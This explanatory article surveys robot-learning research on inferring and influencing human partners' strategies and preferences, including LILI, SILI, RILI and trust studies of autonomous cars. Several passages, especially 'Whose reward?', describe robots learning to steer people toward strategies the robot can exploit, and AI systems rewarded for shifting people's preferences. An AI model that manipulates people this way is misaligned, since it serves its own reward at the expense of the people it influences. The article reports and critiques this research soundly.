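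The grant funds Niekum's research on one of DemPref's assumptions, that people's choices follow reward apart from random mistakes. According to NSF, RLHF methods typically rely on "very strong assumptions" of this kind and ignore many possible sources of error. The project aims to describe more accurately how people form preferences and to use that knowledge to improve AI systems.

Another option is to change how people answer. W. Bradley Knox, who also worked on both papers, says in UT Austin's *Cross-Cutting Edge* that people "can be guided toward one model or another", so that an algorithm built on that model interprets them better. Bıyık and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by having participants rank the features before answering any queries.

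Guidance of this kind assumes that people have a preference to report. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* cites sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot from the context. The paper argues that this is especially common for judgments about values, so it is probably a bigger problem for a language model discussing ethics than for a car learning how fast to merge.

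A newer CAREER award funds Paul Goelz's research at Cornell on users who want different things, whom DemPref would treat as one person. According to NSF, the project will measure how much is lost when an algorithm has only noisy pairwise comparisons instead of people's true preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), disputing that preferences adequately represent human values. If they are right, a robot could have an inaccurate model of what matters to a person even if it predicted every choice that person makes.

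## What happens when the person changes in response to the robot?

DemPref assumes that a person's preferences stay the same while the robot learns them, which is reasonable for 15 questions in one sitting. But people change how they act once they have seen what a robot does. This is a problem for a robot that meets the same person every day.

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an autonomous car learning to slow nearby drivers when there is heavy traffic or construction ahead. The first time a commuter meets the car, she slows down when it does. If it brakes for no reason she can see, she drives around it the next day, and its braking no longer slows her. Her goal may be the same on both days, but her strategy for dealing with the car has changed.

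In the paper's method, LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), the robot learns to predict its partner's next strategy and learns how its own behaviour changes that strategy.

### How LILI predicts and steers a partner

LILI treats the relationship as a series of separate interactions, such as one per commute. The partner follows a single strategy, zⁱ, throughout interaction i, and may then switch:

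zⁱ⁺¹ ~ f(· | zⁱ, τⁱ)

Here τⁱ is the robot's record of the interaction (the states, its own actions and the rewards it received), and f is the partner's rule for changing strategy. The robot never observes z or f directly, which is why the strategy is called "latent".

A neural network called the encoder takes τⁱ and predicts zⁱ⁺¹ as a list of eight numbers. Nobody tells the encoder whether the commuter was "following" or "avoiding" the car, so it needs some other signal to learn from. A second network, the decoder, supplies one. It receives the eight numbers along with a state and an action from the next interaction, and predicts the state that followed and the reward. The researchers train both networks together to make those predictions as accurate as possible:

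max Σ log p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, τⁱ⁻¹)

The sum runs over every step of every interaction after the first. Braking has different results with a driver who follows than with one who avoids, so the decoder can be accurate only if the eight numbers differ between the two.

The third part is a policy that depends on the predicted strategy as well as the current state. Reinforcement learning trains it to maximise

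Σᵢ γⁱ E[Σₜ R(sₜ, zⁱ)]

The inner sum is the reward from one interaction. The outer sum adds these rewards across all interactions, with γ giving later ones less weight. The robot learns to steer its partner because some of the partner's strategies lead to more reward later, not because it gets a separate reward for influencing anyone.

Some invented numbers show how. Suppose braking sharply earns the car 10 points if the commuter is following it, but makes her avoid it the next day, when it earns nothing. The day after that, she follows it again. Slowing gently earns 6 points and keeps her following. A car that considers only today brakes sharply whenever it can and averages 5 points a day. A car that looks further ahead slows gently and averages 6. (With these numbers, gentle slowing wins whenever γ is above two-thirds.)

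Xie and colleagues also trained a version called "LILI (no influence)" that maximises only the current interaction's reward. It predicts the partner's strategy and adapts to it. The full version also chooses its current behaviour to change what the partner does next time.

### What the tests covered

The researchers compared LILI with three other learning algorithms. SAC, or soft actor-critic, is the standard algorithm that LILI uses to train its policy. Alone, it has no model of the partner. SLAC learns a hidden state for the whole environment, which could include the partner's strategy. LILAC models a strategy that changes over time, but not in response to the robot. The researchers also included an "oracle", which received the partner's true strategy.

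In all four simulated settings, LILI earned more reward than the three algorithms and came close to the oracle, but only one setting tested whether the robot could influence its partner. In the other three, a lunar-landing task and two driving tasks, all the partner's strategies were equally good for the robot, so it gained nothing by influencing which one the partner used. Both versions of LILI therefore did equally well. In the lunar-landing task, the landing pad alternated between two places whatever the robot did.

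The exception was a task in which the robot chased a hidden target around a circle. The target moved one way if the robot finished inside the circle and the other way if it finished outside. The no-influence version pursued the target wherever it went. The full version alternated between finishing inside and outside, which kept the target near the robot's starting point. Its final reward was −0.72, compared with −0.54 for the oracle and −5.05 for SAC. But when the target's movements depended on the previous 11 interactions, LILI's reward fell to −4.49, little better than SAC's. Xie and colleagues argue that people rely on shorter histories because their memory and attention are limited.

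In the physical test, two robot arms played air hockey. One learned to block shots from the other, which always aimed away from where the first had last blocked.

| Blocker | Opponent | Shots blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | Robot arm | 18% |
| SAC | Robot arm | 44% |
| LILI | Robot arm | 91% |
| SAC | One expert human | 45% (18 of 40) |
| LILI (no influence) | One expert human | 73% (29 of 40) |

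The blocker also earned a bonus for stopping shots on the left. The opponent spread its shots evenly over left, middle and right against the no-influence version, but shot left 41% of the time against full LILI. It could have shot left at most 50% of the time, because its rule never let it aim at the same place twice in a row.

Stanford HAI's *To Cooperate Better, Robots Need To Think About Hidden Agendas* (2020), a news article about the project, describes the results with a human shooter as similar but less impressive. It doesn't mention that the human played against the version without influence. The researchers tested the full version with people only in a pilot. That version had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, so it missed when people shot imperfectly. The researchers had planned a study with ten or more players, but pandemic restrictions kept them out of the lab until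 mid-June 2020.

The paper acknowledges support from NSF awards 1941722 and 2006388, the Office of Naval Research and JPMorgan Chase. The air hockey work began after the lab announced Sadigh's CAREER award, so its timing fits the award better than DemPref's does.

### Conventions

The lab presents LILI as part of a wider programme on conventions, which Stanford ILIAD's *Learning and Influencing Interactions* defines as compact learned representations of what partners need to know to coordinate. The definition covers a partner's latent strategy, who leads and who follows, and simplified controls for assistive robot arms.

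*On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) uses a narrower definition from the philosopher David Lewis: a convention is an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. Two basketball players might agree that pointing down means a bounce pass, though another signal would have worked as well. Dribbling is not a convention in this sense, because a player needs it with any teammate.

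Their method gives the two kinds of knowledge separate networks. A task network, gᵗ, learns what works with most partners, and a partner network, gᵖ, learns the habits of one partner. The robot multiplies their outputs to get the probability of each action:

π(a | s) ∝ gᵗ(a | s) · gᵖ(a | z)

In this formula, z is the task network's summary of the situation, whereas in LILI it stands for a partner's strategy. With a new partner, the robot keeps what it has learned about the task and starts a new partner network. With a familiar partner on a new task, it keeps the partner network.

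This works only if people carry conventions from one task to another, so the researchers tested that with 23 pairs. The partners sat in separate rooms and scored when both picked the same winning option. When two options were equally good, pairs coordinated better on their first try at a new task if they had already faced the same choice in training. The study involved no AI system. When Shih and colleagues tested their algorithm, they paired it with programs, some built from the pairs' recorded choices.

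That method adapts to a partner's habits. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, went back to influence with SILI, a version of LILI that encourages the partner to settle on one strategy. Its reward is

R = (1 − β) · R_task − β · d(zʲ, zʲ⁻¹)

where d measures how far the partner's predicted strategy has moved since the last interaction, and β sets how much stability counts. A partner who stops changing is easier to learn from. In a simulated driving task, the robot learned to pass early on the left, after which the other car kept to the right, and it was the only learner that avoided every collision. That outcome suits both drivers, but the stability term would reward the robot just as much for holding a partner to a habit that the partner disliked.

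Both papers credit 1941722. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments mainly in simulation and left human partners to future work.

### RILI and human partners

*RILI* (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent), by Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) at Virginia Tech, applied the idea to people. Losey had also co-written the LILI paper. RILI drops LILI's assumption that the partner always changes strategy by the same rule. Its encoder uses the last four interactions instead of one, which may help the robot identify what kind of partner it has. With a new partner, the robot retrains only the encoder and decoder, then chooses the previously learned behaviour with the highest predicted reward.

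In the user study, a robot arm pushed four coloured blocks different distances across a table, and a person stacked them into a tower. The robot's reward depended on how closely the tower matched a target order, which the researchers never revealed to participants. Eighteen people each built 35 towers, working with either RILI or SILI. Over the last five towers, RILI earned significantly more reward than SILI (p < 0.001), even with people who built in a way that was not in its training. SILI often left the blocks at similar distances, so people stacked them more or less at random.

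This is evidence that a robot can learn to steer people without telling them its goal, but the test was an easy one. The researchers had told participants how to build, for example from the top down, because they expected everyone to build from the bottom up otherwise. Participants also had no reason to prefer one tower to another, so the robot's goal never conflicted with theirs.

### People keep adapting

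Drivers do have a reason to resist. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator meet an autonomous car 36 times. The car used an older method, which Sadigh helped develop, that assumes a driver will always respond to the same move in the same way. The car slowed people at first, but by the end they were passing it more often. The simulator drivers had practised to an expert level beforehand, so improved skill is unlikely to explain the change.

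LILI allows for a driver who switches strategy but assumes the rule for switching stays fixed. Sagheb and colleagues let the rule change too. Their robot tracks the strategy z and a second hidden quantity, φ, which describes how the person currently reacts to the robot. In simulation, their robot influenced partners more often than one using a LILI-type method. In a study with 20 drivers, it kept slowing people over 30 encounters on each of two roads, while two versions of an older method lost their effect. The researchers did not test a LILI-type method on people.

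Drivers found the new car harder to predict, which helps explain why it worked. In a related experiment, a drone switched at random between giving way early and late, and the 11 people who crossed its path yielded to it more.

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) measured the downside of unpredictability with 30 people in a lane-merging simulator. Each person encountered three versions of a car, 20 times per version. The first was transparent and made clear that it intended to give way, and people increasingly took advantage of it. The second stayed unpredictable to keep its influence. The third switched between the two styles, becoming unpredictable when too few of its recent merges had succeeded or when the driver seemed to expect it to yield.

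The switching car got drivers to yield about as well as the unpredictable one, and they trusted it more. But its median trust rating was still below the midpoint of the scale, at 3 out of 7, compared with 2 for the unpredictable car and 5 for the transparent one. People were also significantly less comfortable with the switching car than with the transparent car.

### Whose reward?

LILI's objective does not measure whether the robot's influence is good for the person, though Stanford ILIAD writes of robots that "positively influence humans". R is the robot's reward, which the designers write, and Xie and colleagues describe the robot guiding its partner to strategies that the robot "can exploit for higher rewards". In the traffic example, the car builds a speeding driver's trust so that it can slow her later. This may well make her safer, but only because the designers chose a reward that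 happens to protect her.

Sagheb and colleagues' definition of influence has the same gap. A robot's behaviour counts as influential if it changes what the person does and raises the robot's expected reward. The person's own reward is not part of the definition. In their driving studies, participants earned points for making progress and the car earned reward for slowing them down, so the car's success came partly at their expense. (It also caused fewer collisions at the intersection, which was good for both.)

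A robot can learn a person's reward function from preference queries, as DemPref does, and then maximise it, but this works only if the robot can't change the preferences it is learning. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show that treating preferences as fixed can implicitly reward an AI system for shifting them in ways people may not want. A robot could score well by making someone easier to please, for example. The researchers compare eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious.

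They also discuss how the period over which a system maximises reward may partly limit such influence. For example, of the two versions of LILI, the one that counted only reward from the current interaction had no incentive to steer the partner's next strategy, but could still adapt. Counting reward this way would not stop a robot from manipulating someone within a single interaction.

Some recent work on adapting to people over time does not involve steering them. *COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test environment in which robots learn the traits and changing intentions of the simulated people they help. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026) followed six blind people who used a suitcase-shaped guide robot in a museum over three weeks. When a crowd blocked the way, the participants could either ask people to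 move or press a button to have the robot ask.

At first the participants explored what the robot could do. Over the three weeks they formed clearer preferences, increasingly letting the robot talk in noisy or crowded places and speaking for themselves in quieter ones. A preference model trained only in the first week could have missed this change. The robot didn't need such a model, because the participants chose each time whether to press the button.
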